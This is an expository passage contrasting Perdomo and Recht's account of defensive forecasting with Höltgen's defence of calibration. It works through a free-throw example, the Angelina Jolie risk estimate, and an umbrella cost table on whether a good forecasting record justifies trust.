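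Perdomo and Recht conclude that defensive forecasting is bookkeeping, in that it chooses probabilities so that past errors cancel. They give the example of forecasting a basketball player's next free throw by calculating the player's success rate so far and assuming that it will continue. The calculation is valid even if the assumption is false, and no statistic of the past throws can show that the assumption is true. The theorems concern only the calculation. Perdomo and Recht value calibration as an aid to communication, but say that beyond this it "doesn't mean much".

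Höltgen agrees that an event need not have a true probability. In his account, every probability is the output of a prediction method, which selects a few facts about a situation and turns them into a number. For example, doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably because they looked up the rate among women with the same genetic mutation. Other facts or another table of rates could have given a different number. Even the probabilities in a casino depend on the method. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette better than the usual assumption that every number is equally likely.

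But Höltgen rejects the claim that calibration is only an aid to communication. In his view, the main purpose of probabilities is to predict how many events in a set will happen, which is what we need to know when the events matter equally to us. Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day costs 1 and being caught in the rain without one costs 3. The best policy is then to carry it when the forecast is above 0.25. Here are 100 days of calibrated forecasts:

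| Forecast | Days | Wet days | Umbrella | Expected cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 30 | carried | 30 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 4 | left at home | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 34 | | 42 | 42 |

The forecasts alone give the correct total cost, as well as the correct totals for the alternatives, which are 66 for always carrying the umbrella and 102 for never carrying it. So a user can compare these policies without seeing any outcomes. Höltgen proves that this works for every policy based on a threshold if the forecasts are calibrated at each value. It doesn't work for every choice of days to carry the umbrella, since that would require a perfect forecast each day.

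This use of calibration goes beyond communication, but it has the limit that Perdomo and Recht emphasize. A constant forecast of 0.34 is also calibrated on the same 100 days. It leads the user to carry the umbrella every day, and it correctly predicts a loss of 66. Calibration makes the predicted loss accurate, but the user needs more informative forecasts to reduce the loss. Höltgen accepts this and says that calibration shouldn't be the only criterion.

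The harder disagreement is about whether a good record gives us a reason to trust the next forecast. Höltgen argues that it does. Suppose a fixed prediction method is off by 0.2 on average over a large population of events. Fewer than 0.4% of all possible samples of 500 events would then show an average error below 0.05. A good record on 500 events is therefore unlikely to mislead us if past events are a representative sample of a population that includes the future ones. Perdomo and Recht argue that we can't establish this condition from the record.

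The sampling argument suits a weather simulation better than a defensive forecaster. A simulation could have been badly calibrated, so its good record is evidence of how well it fits the weather. A defensive forecaster's record is not such evidence, because the forecaster would have been well calibrated on any weather. Its future calibration doesn't depend on the sample being representative, because the theorem also covers future forecasts. But the umbrella user's losses will stay low only if the patterns that made the forecasts informative continue.
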